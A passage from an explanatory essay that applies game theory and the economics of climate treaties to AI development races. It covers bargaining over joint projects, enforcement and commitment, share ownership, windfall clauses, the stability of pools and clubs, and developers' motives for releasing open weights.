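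The calculation changes if each side has already spent its 20. The laggard with a 10% chance of winning will then keep racing, because it expects 7 from racing and nothing from stopping. The leader expects 63, so the two sides together expect 70 from racing, while a joint project that needs no further spending is worth 90. Pooling again adds 20, all of it from the lower risk. A laggard that has already built its data centres may therefore be a more useful partner than one still deciding whether to build.

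A weak laggard can also be worth including if it has something the leader lacks, such as electricity, specialised chips or skilled researchers. The leader would then give up part of the prize to gain that resource as well as to end the race.

### Dividing the surplus

The joining condition doesn't determine how the parties divide the surplus. A standard solution, from John Nash, gives each party its outside option plus an equal share of the surplus when they can transfer value freely. In the original example, each gets 20 more than it would from racing, so the leader ends up with 49 and the laggard with 21. If they split the cost equally, the leader gets 65.6% of the prize and the laggard gets 34.4%.

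Equal shares, like those Goldstein and Salib propose for an American and Chinese laboratory, would also work at first, because the leader would expect 35 from joining and 29 from racing. But once both sides have paid for their own projects, the leader expects 49 from continuing to race and only 45 from half of the joint project, so it would refuse an equal split. An agreement on equal terms is therefore easier to reach early.

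Optimism is another obstacle. Suppose each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning the race, although they can't both be right. Before they spend anything, each expects 25.5 from racing, or 51 in total, so the 70 available from the joint project is enough to satisfy both. After they have spent the money, each expects 45.5, or 91 in total, but the joint project is worth only 90, so no division satisfies both.

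The leader could also pay the laggard a little more than 1 to stop, then run the project alone and keep nearly 69. The total is the same as for a joint project, so pooling is better than a payment only if the laggard contributes something useful or wants a say in how the AI behaves. The leader could pay in instalments for as long as the laggard's programme stayed closed, but it would need a way to check that the programme was still closed.

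### Whether the winner keeps its promise

In a joint project, the partners contribute before the AI exists and receive most of the benefit afterwards. Suppose that the leader hosts the project, the AI succeeds, and the agreement gives the leader 65.6% of the benefit and its partner 34.4%. If the leader takes everything, it gains its partner's 34.4%, minus whatever the partner or the courts can make it pay. It has a financial reason to honour the agreement only if breaking it would cost at least that 34.4%.

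A penalty agreed in advance may be too small. If the AI turns out to be worth 1,000, the host gains 344 by breaking the agreement. The AI may also strengthen the host's economy and armed forces enough that sanctions or military threats no longer deter it. Rival states also lack an authority that could enforce their agreement the way a state enforces contracts between firms.

The laggard will take this into account before joining. Suppose a broken promise would leave it with nothing. It would then accept a promised 34.4% share only if it thought the leader was at least 36% likely to keep its promise. If the leader offered only the minimum of 12.2%, the laggard would have to be certain that the leader would keep its promise. A larger share can make up for some distrust, but it also increases what the leader would gain by keeping everything.

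Payment in advance avoids part of this problem, and so does shared control of the machines, if neither party can run the AI without the other. But shared control requires the partners to agree on what the AI should do, perhaps long after they sign the contract.

### Partners who expect different things

Two partners may disagree about the facts as well as about their goals. For example, one might expect a new AI system to be safe while the other expects it to be dangerous. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what a jointly owned AI should do. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another, when each owner judges by its own beliefs.

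They show that such a policy cannot always give the owners' interests fixed weights. Instead, at each step the AI chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w* is an owner's initial weight, *P* is the probability the owner originally assigned to what the AI has since observed, and *E* is how good the action is for that owner according to the owner's own beliefs. An owner whose predictions prove more accurate gains influence over what the AI does.

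In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, although neither cares about the colour.

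The formula produces this policy. If the weights start equal, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while dividing it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

For an AI project, the predictions might concern safety tests. Suppose one state expects the system to pass each test with probability 90%, the other expects 50%, and they start with equal weights. If the system passes three tests in a row, the more confident state's share of the weight rises to 85%. If the system fails the first test, that share falls to 17%. Each state expects to gain weight from the tests, so both may prefer this arrangement to a permanent equal split.

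A change in weight does not always change the outcome. If Alice and Bob valued half a cake at 28 instead of 20, both would prefer a certain half to a gamble worth 27. States that mainly want to avoid domination may have a similar preference, since a secure half of the control would give them most of what they want.

Critch and Russell present this as a way to make joint ownership more attractive than an arms race, but they acknowledge that the partners must still be willing to uphold the contract after the implicit bets are settled. This is a serious limitation, because the state that loses influence has the strongest reason to leave just when the policy starts to favor its partners. It might also try to manipulate the tests, since their results decide who has power over the AI.

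The result also assumes that the partners know each other's beliefs and take no further action once the AI is running. It cannot resolve the disagreement in the bargaining example about who would have won the race. If the two sides combine their projects, the race never happens, so the AI cannot observe anything that would show which side was right.

### Selling shares to rivals

One response to the commitment problem is to use property law instead of a new treaty. In Open Global Investment (OGI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025, one or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules and accept investment from individuals and governments worldwide. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on LessWrong, Bostrom expects this to be robust because it relies on property rights already tested in practice. The proposal pools ownership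 and money, but the companies could still compete.

Owning shares in the leader's project can reduce the laggard's incentive to race. In the original example, the leader's project is worth 29 if the laggard races and 70 if it doesn't. If the laggard already owns a fraction *f* of that project, it loses 1 by giving up its own programme but gains 41*f* on its shares, so it prefers to stop if it owns more than 2.4%.

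A near-equal rival needs a much larger stake. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 15 to each. A rival that stops racing gives up 15 and gains 55*f*, where *f* is the share it owns, so it needs to own more than 27%. Bostrom's illustration of the proposal caps any one country's share at perhaps 20%, which would not be enough.

These figures assume that shareholders receive the whole value of the AI. But the host country would tax the profits and gain military and political power that it couldn't distribute as dividends. If only half of the AI's value reached shareholders, the required stakes would double to about 5% and 55%. A 55% stake would give the rival a majority of the company, which the host would be unlikely to allow. OGI therefore seems better suited to weak laggards, friendly states and private investors than to two near-equal powers.

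Bostrom says foreign shareholdings might reduce the urgency or scale of rival countries' AI programmes. He doesn't claim that they would currently persuade America's rivals to abandon those programmes, but he expects shareholdings to have a larger effect if a race becomes clearly very dangerous or one company has an overwhelming lead. Both conditions also lower the payoff from racing in the example.

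The proposal includes several ways to discourage a host government from seizing the company. The company could place data centres in several countries, and influential people at home and abroad would own shares they wanted to protect. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval.

These measures make seizure harder, but they may not prevent it when the stakes are highest. A government that controlled one data centre could copy the model's weights to machines without the shutdown mechanism. Investors might also accept a settlement that preserved their profits but gave the government control. Courts have much less experience with assets that could alter the balance of power between states than with ordinary property disputes.

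A treaty organisation could give governments a more direct role. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models its proposal on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a satellite network. The paper argues that most of the benefit would come from the project having a monopoly on AGI development and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The monopoly also matters in the worked example, where half of the surplus depends on ending the race, because an outside competitor could keep the danger high.

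Bostrom argues that an international project could be slow to set up and hard to secure against espionage, because its staff would come from many countries. The partners would also have to fund it, whereas the open global investment (OGI) model could raise private money. A treaty may give a rival state more of the control it wants, but the host would still be tempted to seize the finished system.

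### Promising part of a windfall

Developers could also share the benefits of AI without sharing ownership. Under a windfall clause, a firm promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. How this affects a race depends on who would receive the money.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, consider two teams where the loser would normally get nothing. If the winner must give the loser a third of the prize, losing becomes half as good as winning, which is equivalent to lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5. With µ = 2, this cuts the probability of disaster by a little under half, whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. The reduction comes from restraint, as the teams take more precautions but never work together.

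If the winner gives the same third to a charity that neither team cares about, the danger does not change. Winning is worth less, but so is avoiding a disaster, and the loser still gets nothing. A gift to the public would make the race safer only to the extent that the developers valued its effects.

A firm may sign such a clause early because a windfall seems unlikely and the expected cost is low. But if the windfall arrived, the firm would have its strongest reason to escape the clause. A court might enforce a promise to a named rival, but nobody may have a clear right to sue over a vague promise to humanity. States face the same problem, and they have no court above them to enforce their promises.

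Sharing access to the AI would meet some of a laggard's needs that money could not, such as help with research or defence. However, the leader could cut off access at any time. A copy of the weights would be a more dependable benefit for the laggard, because the leader couldn't take it back. The project would have to supply new copies as the model improved, or the first would soon become outdated. Each copy would also give thieves another target, and either partner could use its copy to start a new race.

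## How many parties a pool can hold when outsiders also benefit

A joint project between two parties ends when either one leaves, but a pool of ten can survive the loss of a member. Each member of the larger pool therefore has a reason to leave, since it may still be able to use what the other nine produce. Economists have studied this problem mainly through environmental treaties, where a country that refuses to cut its emissions still benefits from cuts elsewhere. Such treaties limit what members do rather than pool their resources, but the same reasoning applies to pooling whenever the results reach developers that did not contribute.

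### Why members leave a large pool

An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining while everyone else's membership stays the same, a definition d'Aspremont and colleagues gave for cartels in 1983. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that treaties no third party can enforce do little good when many countries share the resource.

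An example with ten identical developers shows why. Suppose they do safety research that all ten can read. A developer that does an amount *x* pays *x*²/2, and each of the ten receives the total amount done. A developer on its own considers only its own benefit, so it does 1 unit. A member of a pool of *k* considers the benefit to all *k* members, so it does *k* units. The pool produces *k*² in total and the outsiders produce 1 each, which gives these payoffs:

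Member: *k*² + (10 − *k*) − *k*²/2

Outsider: *k*² + (10 − *k*) − 1/2

| Pool size | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

When one member leaves a pool of four, total research falls from 22 units to 16. The leaver now does 1 unit instead of 4, and the remaining three do 3 each because they have one fewer partner to consider. The leaver therefore loses 6 in benefits but saves 7.5 in costs. In general, staying in a pool of *k* members is at least as good as leaving only if *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, so a stable pool has at most three members. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) derives the same condition for identical countries that cut emissions.

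The ten developers get a total of 95 with no pool, 143 with a pool of three and 500 if all ten join. The largest stable pool therefore achieves about 12% of the possible gain. The limit of three does not depend on the number of developers, so with a hundred developers the largest stable pool would achieve only about 0.1% of the possible gain. Finus and McGinty (2015) call this the "paradox of cooperation", meaning that stable agreements achieve little when cooperation would matter most.

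The ten could try to prevent departures by agreeing to dissolve the pool if anyone left. A leaver would then get 9.5, so a pool of any size would be stable. But the threat is hard to believe, because if one member left a pool of four, the other three would get 11.5 each by staying together and 9.5 by dissolving. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, similarly criticizes theories that assume such a strong punishment. These theories predict that all countries will cooperate, so they explain little about why environmental cooperation so often fails.

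### Results that only members can use

Now suppose the pool can withhold its results from outsiders, and each outsider's work is private too. Each member of a pool of *k* receives *k*² at a cost of *k*²/2, for a net gain of *k*²/2. A developer alone gets 0.5. A developer always gains by joining, and existing members gain from each new arrival. All ten developers therefore join and get 50 each, and a member that left would get only 0.5.

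Most AI research lies between these cases, because rivals learn part of what a developer knows from its papers, its products and the staff they hire away. Let β be the spillover, the fraction of a developer's work that reaches those outside its pool. A member gets *k*²/2 + β(10 − *k*), and one that leaves gets 1/2 + β[(*k* − 1)² + 10 − *k*]. Staying is at least as good when

β ≤ (*k* + 1) / [2(*k* − 1)].

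| Spillover β | Largest stable pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6 |
| 0.6 | All ten |
| 0.5 or less | Any number of developers |

All ten parties therefore stay in the pool until about 61% of its work leaks to outsiders. The limit of three returns only when outsiders get nearly everything, as they might if the pool published its weights. Two AI projects run by the same members could have very different prospects. Safety findings are valuable partly because every developer can apply them, so a pool that produces them will probably have a high β. A pool that trains a model and keeps the weights secure will have a lower β.

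### Rivals and unequal partners

The example leaves out rivalry, which can break up even a small pool. When two of the ten developers pool freely available research, they get 10 each, up from 9.5 without a pool, but the eight outsiders get 11.5 each. Suppose each developer judges its outcome by its own payoff minus a fraction of the others' average payoff, and contributions stay the same. The pair then breaks up if that fraction is more than about 27%, and a pool of three breaks up at any fraction above zero.

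If only members can use the results, rivalry can instead lead them to keep a developer out. Suppose the strongest pool also wins a prize of 100, which its members share equally, but only if at least one developer remains outside for it to beat. With all ten in the pool, there is no prize and each gets 50. In a pool of nine, each gets 40.5 from research and 11.1 from the prize, or 51.6 in total. The nine would therefore shut out the tenth, although it wants to join and would add to their research. They would admit it if the prize were below 85.5.

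Differences between members can make a large pool possible, provided members can pay each other. In the earlier example of research that everyone can read, suppose one developer values each unit five times as much as each of the others does. If it forms a pool with three others, each member does 8 units. The developer that values the research most gets 158 by staying and 87.5 by leaving. Each of the others gets 6 by staying and 27.5 by leaving, so it needs a payment of 21.5 to stay. After making all three payments, which total 64.5, the first developer is still 6 better off than if it left. To hold all ten developers together, it would have to value the research about 19 times as much as each of the others.

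Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge consider countries that differ either in the cost of cutting emissions or in the harm they suffer from pollution. Without payments between countries, neither kind of difference helps much. With payments, differences in cost still have little effect, but differences in harm allow much larger agreements, because one or two countries that suffer badly can pay many others to take part. Finus and McGinty also find that asymmetry can help. In a pool for safety research, a government that is unusually worried about a catastrophe, and rich enough to act on that worry, might pay others to take part. A government that mainly wants to be first would have much less reason to do so.

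### A fee for sharing in pairs

A pool of two developers avoids the problem of size because it meets the condition above at any level of spillover. But it can still harm outsiders, since two developers that share resources may build dangerous AI sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that a regulator match developers that could usefully share compute, data or findings about model design. The regulator would charge a fee for the damage from each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Economists call such a fee "Pigouvian" because it makes people pay for a harm they impose on others.

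The research is meant to narrow the "suicide region" in Tan's model by making deployment safer. In the earlier example, the region ran from 2 to 12 when the chance of safe deployment was 50%. At 90%, it would run from 1.1 to 2.2. Research alone would eliminate the region only if it made safe deployment certain.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* sets three conditions for the scheme to work. Developers must do better by using the regulator than by dealing directly or not sharing. The fee must match the acceleration the deal causes. The fund must improve safety without advancing capabilities, which may be difficult because some alignment research makes models more useful.

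The first two conditions can conflict. Suppose a deal does 4 units of damage to everyone else, and two developers would have to spend 3 to find each other, negotiate over intellectual property and check each other's conduct. If the regulator saves them this trouble but charges 4, they will deal directly and pay nothing towards safety. If it charges just under 3, they will use it, but the fee will not cover the damage. The regulator could charge the full 4 only if it could also prohibit private deals. If the deal would not have happened without the regulator because finding a partner was too expensive, the regulator causes the acceleration it then has to offset.

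### A closed club that shares its models

A larger group could share model weights and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and cut off any member that held back its own. Each member might have more to lose from expulsion as the group grows, but the coalition models above cannot show whether this makes the group steadily safer from cheating. As Finus points out, those models cover only whether a country joins and assume that members then do what they promised.

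Suppose the ten developers with excludable results play repeatedly. An honest member of a club of ten gets 50 per round. A member that does only the 1 unit it would do for itself, while using the other nine's work, gets 90.5 per round until the others catch and expel it, and 0.5 per round after that. In a club of *k*, a member gains (*k* − 1)²/2 per round by cheating and loses (*k*² − 1)/2 per round if expelled. Both amounts grow with the club, but the gain grows faster, from a third of the loss in a club of two to two thirds in a club of five and 82% in a club of ten.

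If δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, honesty is the better choice when the chance of catching a cheat in each round is at least

[(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)] × (1 − δ)/δ.

With δ at 0.9, a club of two needs a 4% chance and a club of ten needs 9%. These requirements are low, so imperfect audits can be enough, but the requirements rise quickly under less favourable assumptions.

| Club of ten, δ = 0.9 | Chance of catching a cheat that the club needs per round |
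|---|---|
| Audits never accuse an honest member | 9% |
| An expelled member can still get 20 per round from models it has copied | 15% |
| Audits wrongly expel an honest member 5% of the time | 18% |
| There is a 30% chance per round that the contest ends | 48% |

The second row matters because a club cannot take back weights it has already handed over. The third row assumes that the other members stay, and even then the risk of wrongful expulsion reduces the value of honest membership by nearly a third. In the last row, a breakthrough may end the contest before the club can punish anyone. A member that trained a small model below the auditors' threshold and then scaled it up quickly might not face any later rounds.

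The folk theorem in game theory holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. The basic version assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every player sees what all the others did in each earlier round. A club that relies on random audits doesn't meet this assumption. Other versions allow for imperfect information, but the club has to show that its audits are informative enough to satisfy them. The theorem also doesn't make cooperation a dominant strategy. Universal cheating remains an equilibrium, because a member gains nothing by being honest if all the others will cheat whatever it does.

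### Who could join the proposed projects

Membership rules affect which pools can form. Finus reports results from a climate model with twelve world regions. With a single treaty that any region may join, no coalition is stable, but three are stable if existing members must unanimously approve each new one. Their veto prevents a region from joining a small treaty and driving the others out by pushing them to do more than suits them. Finus suggests that bodies such as NATO and the European Union are more stable partly because they can refuse applicants and partly because their benefits go mainly to members.

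Proposals for international AI projects differ on this point. Some are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its member states pay for machines that none would build alone, and it publishes its findings. An AI laboratory that did the same would face the free riding in the first example, and could attract enough members only if they valued access to its machines and staff. The Multinational AGI Consortium would instead have its members pool advanced AI development under central international control and would prohibit it elsewhere.

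Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat sold a commercial service, and Forethought proposes a project modeled on it, though without confidence in every detail. A small group of democracies would found the project. Votes would depend on ownership shares, and the United States would hold 52%. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project and divide control of the chips and the weights among themselves.

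A 52% share makes the project easier for the United States to accept, but the other members could never outvote it on decisions that need only a simple majority. They would have to rely on the rules for controlling chips and weights, or on some decisions requiring a larger majority. The design also avoids locking in major decisions where possible. This leaves room to admit a rival such as China later, but gives the rival little assurance about the terms it would join on.

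A reader's comment on the forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, which might be enough to make it undesirable. Under the condition for β, leaks would affect membership as well as security. If more countries have access to the weights, more of the work may reach outsiders. A pool of ten could hold together at a spillover of 60%, but at 70% there would be room for only six members.

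Middle powers, meaning states with money and engineers but no leading developer, might pool compute among themselves. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so five of them could share one for under $8 billion each. Free riding is less of a problem here than with knowledge, because the owners can refuse machine time to anyone who hasn't paid. But machine time used by one member is unavailable to the others, so adding a member saves them money only if it contributes to the cost.

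The greater danger to such a pool may be a better offer from a leading developer. In the example with excludable results, a pool of five gives each member 12.5. If a leader offers one member slightly more, that member leaves and the other four get only 8 each. The leader can then draw away the next member with a little over 8, and the one after that with a little over 4.5. Each departure lets the leader offer less to the next member, so the pool would need long contracts or a penalty for leaving.

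The shareholding proposal described earlier has the loosest membership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* presents it as more inclusive and practical than projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon.

| Design | Who may join | Who is left out | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory modelled on CERN | States that help to pay for it | States that don't pay | Use whatever it publishes, or run their own projects |
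| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that accept central control | States that refuse it | Continue development if members can't stop them |
| Project modelled on Intelsat | A small group of democracies at first | Other states, including China | Negotiate for access, or race against the project |
| Middle-power compute pool | States that the founders accept | Leading AI powers and states that can't pay | Offer members better terms, or withhold chips |
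| Open global investment | Governments and private investors | Those without money to invest | Buy shares and keep their own programmes |

Payments between members could bring more parties into any of these projects. In the climate model, Finus compares six rules for dividing the gains. The most successful rule, which divides them in proportion to current emissions, supports a coalition of the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters. Equal shares support a coalition of only China, India and Eastern Europe, and the gain over no cooperation is less than half as large. The rules based on fairness all do worse than those that leave the strongest regions close to where they started. An AI project that gave every member an equal share might similarly lose the members it most needed.

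### When pools become rival blocs

In climate policy, several small agreements can be better than one. Finus finds that global welfare over a century reaches 2,452 billion dollars when regions in the model may form separate treaties whose members can veto new entrants, compared with 1,960 billion with no treaty, 2,190 billion with the best single treaty under the same veto, and 6,031 billion with full cooperation. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly predicts that if talks among the twenty or so largest emitters broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall and welfare rise.

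Results about climate treaties do not carry over directly to AI. When one group of countries cuts emissions, the others benefit, but a more powerful model in one bloc may threaten the rest. Rival pools for safety research could work like rival climate treaties if they published their findings. Rival pools that build frontier models are more likely to resemble military alliances.

Suppose six of the ten developers with excludable results form a pool, and each developer's payoff is its own gain minus half the gain of a developer on the other side. If the other four stay separate, each pool member's payoff is 17.75 and each outsider's is −8.5. If the four form a second pool, their payoff rises to −1 each and that of the six falls to 14. The first pool therefore gives the outsiders a stronger reason to combine and its own members a reason to obstruct them, perhaps by denying them chips.

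Both sides would still do better in a single pool of all ten, where each member gets 50. The six would refuse only if they expected to win a prize worth more than 216 to them in total by staying apart, or if they doubted that the larger pool would last. Without a prize, they would refuse if they thought the larger pool had less than a 28% chance of holding together and that its collapse would leave them with nothing. Two blocs are therefore most likely when the first to build AGI expects to dominate the others, or when each side suspects that the other would take the pool's results and leave.

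Combining separate developers into two blocs reduces the number of competitors, which usually makes a race safer in the models described earlier. But it may also increase enmity, if a contest between firms becomes a contest between states. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams don't know anyone's capability and µ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.3 have a 33% risk of disaster, while two blocs with an enmity of 1 have a 50% risk. Forming the blocs makes this race safer only if enmity between them stays below 0.75.

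The risk also depends on who combines with whom, as with the mergers discussed earlier. If all capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster. If the laggards pool their work and close the gap to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%. If some of them instead join the leader and extend its lead to 0.5, the leader can take full precautions. A pool of middle powers could therefore make a race more dangerous unless it stayed well behind the leader or used its position to press for an agreement on restraint.

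Two blocs may find such an agreement easier to negotiate than ten developers would, because each has only one other party to deal with. But a bloc can keep the agreement only if all of its members do. If each of five members independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do is 77%. With six members it falls to 74%, just below the 75% confidence that a hunter needs in a single partner in Skyrms's stag hunt.

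## Why a developer would release its model openly

Open release is a form of pooling that involves no restraint. A pool holds together more easily when its members can keep their results from outsiders, yet several companies have repeatedly published the weights of models that were expensive to train. Presumably they expect to gain from it.

### Helping yourself and helping rivals

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat release as a move in a race. Each developer's position measures its scientific progress. Each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible or, if it is behind, as close as possible.

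If developer *i* opens its model, outsiders fix bugs and contribute improvements, and a better reputation helps it recruit. Together these advance it by δᵢ. The release also advances each rival *j*, which can study the model and build on it, by Δᵢⱼ. The final position of developer *i* is

*d*ᵢ + δᵢ*a*ᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢ*a*ⱼ over all its rivals *j*.

Here *d*ᵢ is developer *i*'s position if nobody releases anything, and *a* is 1 for a developer that opens its model and 0 for one that keeps it closed. A developer opens its model when its own gain from doing so exceeds the rise in its best rival's position.

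In the following example, each of three developers gains 5 by opening.

| Developer | Position | What its release gives its best rival | Gap if it stays closed | Gap if it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10, to B | 5 ahead | Level |
| B | 95 | 6, to A | 5 behind | 6 behind |
| C | 60 | 2, to A | 40 behind | 37 behind |

Developer A would lose its whole lead by releasing its model openly, so it stays closed, and so does developer B. Developer C releases its model because it gains more than A does. If C's release also gives B a gain of 2, A and B move up together and neither has a reason to change its choice, so this outcome is an equilibrium.

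Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers further behind in the race have more reason to release their models openly. However, the condition for opening does not include C's own position. C opens only because its release is worth so little to A, the leader. If A gained 6 from the release, C would stay closed however far behind it was. The prediction therefore assumes that a leader learns little from a trailing developer's model.

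The leading developer plausibly gains little from a rival's open weights, since it already has a better model, but it could gain more from new methods. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a technical report along with its Kimi K3 model and says its techniques raised computing efficiency by 250%, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). If the claim is right, a rival with far more chips than Moonshot might gain more from the report than Moonshot gained from publishing it.

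The prediction could also reverse if only first place were rewarded. Mladenovic and colleagues describe the race as winner-takes-all, but the payoff in their model changes smoothly with the gap, so C benefits from being 37 behind instead of 40, although it would still lose. Under a strict winner-takes-all prize, that improvement would be worth nothing, and a leader that was 40 ahead could open without harm as long as it stayed in front.

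### Releasing only part of a model

In a second version of the model, each developer can choose any degree of openness from 0 to 1. A developer that is half open gets half of its own gain and gives its rivals half of theirs. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that this version always has an equilibrium in which no developer randomises.

Most developers would still release either everything or nothing. If a small release helps a developer more than it helps its best rival, a larger one usually does too. The exception is when a larger release would put a different rival in front. Suppose C's release would give B 12 instead of 2.

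| C's openness | A | B | C | C's gap to its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 100 | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| Half open | 101 | 101 | 62.5 | 38.5 |
| Fully open | 102 | 107 | 65 | 42 |

C does best at exactly one half. Beyond that point B becomes the best rival, and B gains faster than C. If C had to choose between opening fully and staying closed, it would stay closed.

Mladenovic and colleagues also give equations that a computer can solve to find these equilibria. As printed, the equations include the gains of only one best rival for each developer, so they would miss this outcome, in which A and B are tied and both limit what C will release.

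Developers who release a model openly usually publish the weights but keep the training data and much of the method private. They can also use a licence to decide who benefits. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Moonshot lets ordinary users run Kimi K3.1 Pro freely but requires very large operators to negotiate a separate agreement. Terms like these can preserve most of the help from small outside developers while limiting what the strongest competitors can do with the model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats the degree of openness as a competitive choice, which a developer can use to cut costs or enter a market where customers care most about price.

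*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that Mladenovic and colleagues assume developers decide whether to open a model while still building it. But a developer with a finished model can also sell access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. A longer delay would also make the release less useful to rivals. If A waited until B had caught up with the old model on its own, B might gain 3 from the weights instead of 10, so A would gain more than B from the release.

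### Finding the equilibrium

Mladenovic and colleagues consider the case where each developer must either open its model fully or keep it closed. They find that it is NP-hard to determine whether any equilibrium exists in which at least one developer opens, which means no known method stays fast in every case as the number of developers grows. The obvious method is to check every combination of choices, but the number of combinations doubles with each added developer, from 8 for three developers to 1,024 for ten and about a trillion for forty.

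A computer can check 1,024 combinations almost instantly, so the result matters little for a race between a few leading developers. The proof also uses games in which some releases set a rival back, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard when every release helps everyone.

Measuring the gains is a bigger difficulty. Mladenovic and colleagues warn that a small error in these numbers can change their results by altering which rival is best placed. Their model isn't based on data, so it can show which comparison a developer should make but can't predict what a particular company will do.

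### Whether the result is good for progress

Mladenovic and colleagues measure social good by total scientific progress, the sum of all positions. They claim that an equilibrium maximises this total if and only if each developer opens when its own gain is at least as large as the rise in its best rival's position, and stays closed otherwise. They give no proof, and the claim can't be right when all gains are positive.

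Every release then adds to total progress, since it advances both the developer and its rivals. The total is greatest when every developer releases its model. In the first example, A follows the rule by staying closed, but this lowers its own progress by 5 and B's by 10. B's decision reduces the total by another 11, so the equilibrium is at least 26 below the maximum. Staying closed would maximise total progress only if a release did more harm than good to the developers' combined positions.

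A simpler version of the condition also mistakenly compares a developer's own gain with what it receives from rivals' releases, rather than with what rivals gain from its own release.

With the claim corrected, the model implies that competition produces less openness than would maximize total progress, though more progress isn't necessarily better if it brings more danger. The model also shows why a general subsidy for openness could be wasteful. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some requirements, and Mladenovic and colleagues note that developers could put the savings into research. If the exemption were worth 3 to each developer in the example, B would switch to opening its model, because its gain of 8 would exceed the 6 it gives A. A would stay closed, and C would get the exemption for a release it would have made anyway.

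### What earlier economics found

Economists studied why firms give away valuable knowledge long before AI developers began publishing weights. In *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2009) consider users who improve a product and then reveal the improvement to everyone, including competitors. A manufacturer can refine the improvement and sell it back to all of them. This helps the innovator's rivals, but Harhoff and colleagues find that under realistic conditions the innovator still gains from revealing it. Open AI models are a close parallel, since cloud companies and chip makers adapt them to run on their machines.

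Henkel finds that two competing firms can both gain by revealing their work. In his model, the firms need the same two technologies, but each depends more on a different one. Each can improve the technology that matters most to it and use the other firm's work on the other technology. Choosing whether to reveal can then be a coordination game like the stag hunt.

In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, two developers cannot both gain from open releases, because each cares only about the gap between them. Henkel's firms care about profit, and both can earn more at once. Two laggards that mainly want customers may therefore have good reason to use each other's releases, but two developers that each want to be first do not.

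Jansen considers another motive, discouraging a competitor. A firm that reveals a good technology shows its rival how strong it is, but also lets the rival copy the technology. If copying is free, at most one of two firms shares anything in equilibrium. When the firms' technologies come from similar ranges, there is an equilibrium in which neither shares. A developer might publish an impressive model partly to make rivals doubt that they can catch up, but this works only if the loss of confidence affects them more than what they learn from the model.

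### Motives beyond the race

The race model leaves out most of a company's business. One of the clearest omissions is earnings from complements, which are products that customers buy to use with an AI model. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from selling access to its AI model and 100 from cloud services. If releasing the model openly would cost it 8 of the 10, the release is profitable when it raises cloud earnings by more than 8%. A developer that sells only model access has no complement earnings to offset the loss.

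The Chinese company Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model under a permissive licence in August 2026 and sells models from DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside its own. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* interprets this as a plan to earn more from cloud services than from model fees. Nvidia has a similar incentive. It released open models for companies to run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, and many of those servers use Nvidia's chips.

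Companies in other industries have also released their technology openly. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) studied makers of computer components, who had traditionally kept their drivers secret. Drivers are the software that lets an operating system control a component. Customers who used the open operating system Linux asked for open drivers, and some makers learned that releasing them was good for business. As more makers did so, openness became one of the ways they competed.

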